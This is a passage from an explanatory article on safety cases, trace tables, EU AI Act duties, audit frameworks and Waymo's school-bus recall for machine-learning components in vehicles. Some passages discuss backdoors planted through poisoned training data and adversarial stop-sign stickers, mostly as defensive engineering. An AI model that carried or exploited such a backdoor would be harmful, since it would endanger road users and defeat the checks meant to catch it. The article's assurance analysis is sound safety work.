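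The hazard in the row becomes the main claim, and the requirements become the claims below it. The rating determines how strong the evidence has to be. The remaining risk appears as a stated exception, and the team uses the review trigger to tell when a claim has lapsed. If somebody shows that the supplier had access to the originals, claim 2 fails, and the team can see from the diagram that the car now relies on claim 3 alone.

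The evidence comes from several stages of testing. Zeller and colleagues test the model by itself, then with the train's other software in simulation, then on the actual hardware with physical sensors, and finally on the track. Track tests begin in "shadow mode", in which the new software processes live data but doesn't control the train. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before release.

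Shadow mode is a safe way to find wrong outputs, but it provides less evidence of their consequences, because the train doesn't act on them and so never enters the situations they would cause.

### A complete file and a weak argument

The main criticism of safety cases is that a complete file can hide a weak argument. The people who write the case usually want the product approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. A reviewer with hundreds of documents to check may confirm only that each one exists.

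In the best-known example, a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

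BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, an earlier catalogue for auditing AI, similarly warns that an audit report doesn't by itself mean that a service's robustness or data quality is appropriate for a particular use. Customers have to evaluate that risk themselves.

Defenders of safety cases reply that weak arguments exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and that written ones are easier to criticize. SMIRK's safety case is evidence for both sides. It had gone through formal reviews, yet it didn't explain the looser test limit on repeated misses. But outsiders can see the discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published both limits.

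The reply is convincing only if somebody attacks the argument. A manufacturer can make that more likely by requiring a written reason for every link between a test and a requirement, and by recording evidence for and against each claim. It can also pay a reviewer from outside the project to look for ways the main claim could be false. None of this guarantees a sound argument, but a reviewer who has to name the weakest link must examine the argument as well as check that the files are there.

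### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires some of these records for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the lifecycle, including a review of data collected after the system goes on sale. Developers must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale and updates afterwards. The documentation must cover the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures, signed and dated test reports, cybersecurity measures and changes over the lifecycle. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

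The Act doesn't prescribe a trace table, but a manufacturer could use one as an index to this documentation. The manufacturer would still have to decide what "appropriate" means for its product. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* links the Act's duties to specific checks. For robustness against attacks, it lists one method, red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Red teaming works much better for altered stop signs than for poisoned data, because testers who attack the finished car are unlikely to guess the trigger.

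#### Safety components

An AI system in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the safety law covering the product requires a third-party assessment. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

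Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance or quality control don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that only makes a battery charge faster has no safety purpose, but it would qualify if a wrong output could start a fire. A manufacturer therefore has to trace the consequences of a failure, as in a hazard analysis, even if it describes the product as a convenience feature.

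#### Vehicles and dates

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and those on vehicle approval, trains and aircraft are in Section B. For Section B products, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final provisions apply in full. Each industry's own law is meant to include matching requirements eventually, so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy two overlapping systems.

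In February 2026, Taylor Wessing found that no such requirements existed yet for AI in vehicles. Until they exist, a carmaker has to satisfy the general approval rules, including UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates. Authorities use ISO 26262 and related standards as a reference for the state of the art.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They moved machinery to Section B and postponed the high-risk requirements, because the standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance weren't ready:

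| Product | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as safety components for managing road traffic | Directly | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of Section A products, such as medical devices | Directly, together with the product's own law | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
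| Cars, trains and aircraft | Through future rules under each industry's own law | No common date |

Where the requirements apply directly, older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type. The article doesn't specify whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change. If authorities decide that it does, some manufacturers may delay useful updates to avoid a full assessment.

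The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act's risk management with the procedures that companies already use. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified documentation form.

### The A5 audit framework

In July 2026, Germany's BSI published a draft of its AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), which the security company usd summarises in *A5* (2026). The draft provides criteria and an audit method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. It is meant for providers, operators and others responsible for developing or overseeing such systems. BSI invited comments until 31 August 2026.

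The first criteria form a baseline module that doesn't depend on the technology or the application. The audit method follows C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud services, and is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than financial statements. C5 has two kinds of report. In the first, auditors assess whether a company's controls are suitably designed at a particular date. In the second, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. If A5 keeps this distinction, only the second kind would show that a rule against unchecked changes to training data worked in practice.

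A baseline that fits every application can't list the hazards of a particular car. An A5 audit could provide evidence for the first row of the trace table, for instance by confirming that the manufacturer logs all access to its data. It couldn't establish that a false lane leads to a head-on collision or that the steering limit is strict enough. Those links have to come from the vehicle's hazard analysis.

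### Which changes reopen the analysis

According to Zeller and colleagues, railway operators traditionally update safety-critical software only every few months or years, because reassessment takes so long. They expect models to change more often, for three reasons: operators discover anomalies, the surroundings change, or new legislation makes additional tests compulsory. Each change has to be followed through the layers, but not always equally far:

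| Change | Where to start | How far to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| New data, not yet used for training | Source, labels and independence from the test data | To the threat analysis if the supplier is new |
| Retraining | All tests of the ML component, with separate results for each group | Up to driving tests of the entire system |
| Wider operational design domain | Hazard analysis of the entire system | Down to the data, then back up through all tests |
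| Newly published attack | Feasibility rating in the threat analysis | Up to a layer that demonstrably stops the attack |
| New software or hardware around the model | Requirements that depend on the changed part | Up to driving tests; down to the model if its inputs or requirements change |

New data can't affect the car until a model learns from it. Even clean data matters at that point, because adding clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found.

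Engineers usually have to trace the effects of retraining up to the whole system, because a retrained model can make new errors even if its overall error rate doesn't rise. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 90. If both models miss only 40 of the same pedestrians, the new one misses 50 whom the old one detected, and those 50 might all be children. Testers therefore need to compare individual cases as well as totals, and then check how the rest of the car handles the new errors.

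A wider operational design domain is the only change on the list that always starts with the hazard analysis. If SMIRK's developers allowed it on ordinary roads, with other cars following behind, its ghost braking could be rated ASIL D. The model would be the same, but the team would need a new justification for the old limit on false detections, as well as training and test data from the new roads.

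A newly published attack can make an old rating wrong even if the car hasn't changed. Once instructions for the stickers are public, the attacker in the second row no longer needs a month, expert skills or confidential knowledge. The score falls from 18 to 1, feasibility rises to high, and the risk value rises from 4 to 5. The team should then try the attack on the detector. If the detector resists it at all relevant distances, the team can record the result and stop. If the car relies on its tracker to fill gaps in detection, the team has to repeat the driving tests.

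Some changes to a vehicle also reopen its official approval. According to Taylor Wessing, this depends on whether the change affects characteristics that were relevant to the approval. A manufacturer needs the trace table to check this, since a small software change can affect a requirement that nobody on that software's team works on.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software change unrelated to school buses.

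Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

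| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release widely |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
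| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin, Texas, after a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall solved the problem |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the first investigation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault but no collisions.

#### One change and two requirements

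The fault arose from the interaction of two reasonable requirements, that the car stay stopped for a school bus and that it not block priority vehicles. Both depended on the prediction software. If a trace table had recorded this dependence, the team that changed the predictions would have known to run the school-bus tests.

Those tests would have missed the fault if they counted as passed once the car had stopped, because the car drove off afterwards. Waymo's report doesn't describe the tests before the August release, so we can't tell whether the company had no suitable test or had one that failed to trigger the fault. The report also mentions "successful validation" of the fix without describing the validation.

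The fix addressed the cause Waymo had found by making its vehicles prioritize staying still for the bus over keeping out of the way. But a hazard can have several causes, and closing the row for one cause in a trace table doesn't close the rows for the others.

#### After the fix

The January 2026 incident had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

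The car at first waited, as it should have, but a person overruled it. A trace table would list the cause under the entire system, which includes the people who operate it, with the manager of remote assistance as the owner. One possible requirement is that a single answer from remote assistance can't release the car while its cameras still show flashing lights. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

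In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

This doesn't yet show that the fix failed. About two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and up to nine months of school traffic have followed. Even if the fix had prevented three quarters of incidents, there would have been slightly more after it than before (9 × 0.25 = 2.25, compared with 2), assuming the cars met school buses equally often each month. To judge the fix, we would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix, sorted by cause. The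 site Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the total count is hidden, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

A fix that prevented three quarters of incidents would still leave a serious problem. The Austin school district had complained in a letter, quoted by Government Technology, that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". The letter described a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

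Waymo could also have reduced the risk by narrowing the operational design domain until it had better evidence. Authorities in Texas asked it to suspend service in school districts, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient. In a 2026 recall over closed construction zones, by contrast, Waymo restricted motorway driving while it developed the remedy, according to NHTSA. Lifting such a restriction widens the domain again, so it should reopen the hazard analysis.

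### Continuous auditing

Waymo's software changed in August, November and probably many times since, so an audit certificate from July 2025 would have been weak evidence about the car that passed a bus in September. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), Lupo, Vo and Locke argue that document-based audits at a single point in time can't keep up with rapidly changing AI. They write about AI agents inside organisations, but frequent updates cause the same difficulty in vehicles.

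Continuous auditing replaces some occasional inspections with automatic checks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes TS 104008, a specification for it published by the European standards body ETSI. The auditors decide which system and requirements to cover, then turn each requirement into something measurable. Software collects the measurements and compares them with the requirements throughout the system's lifecycle. A company can use the results for self-assessment, third-party assessment or certification.

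For the trace table, this means giving each review trigger a measurement where possible. For the stop-sign row, the manufacturer could track how often its cars fail to detect a sign that is on the map, and reopen the row when the rate passes a limit. For the poisoning row, error rates from the road would reveal little about a hidden backdoor, so software could instead compare the fingerprint of the training data with the approved one before each training run, and block the run if they differ.

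Automatic checks also cover only what someone has thought to measure. Before September 2025, a manufacturer might have counted how often its cars failed to stop for school buses, but not how often they stopped but set off again too early. Data from outside the company can help fill such gaps. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the Austin school district reported multiple cases to the authorities.

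Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case soon after the wide release, but the last car didn't get the fix until 56 days later. The company needed time to recognise a pattern, find the cause and test the change, and a dashboard can't do most of that work. A manufacturer should therefore decide in advance what its cars will do until a fix is installed, such as avoiding roads near schools at the start and end of the school day, and record who can order it.
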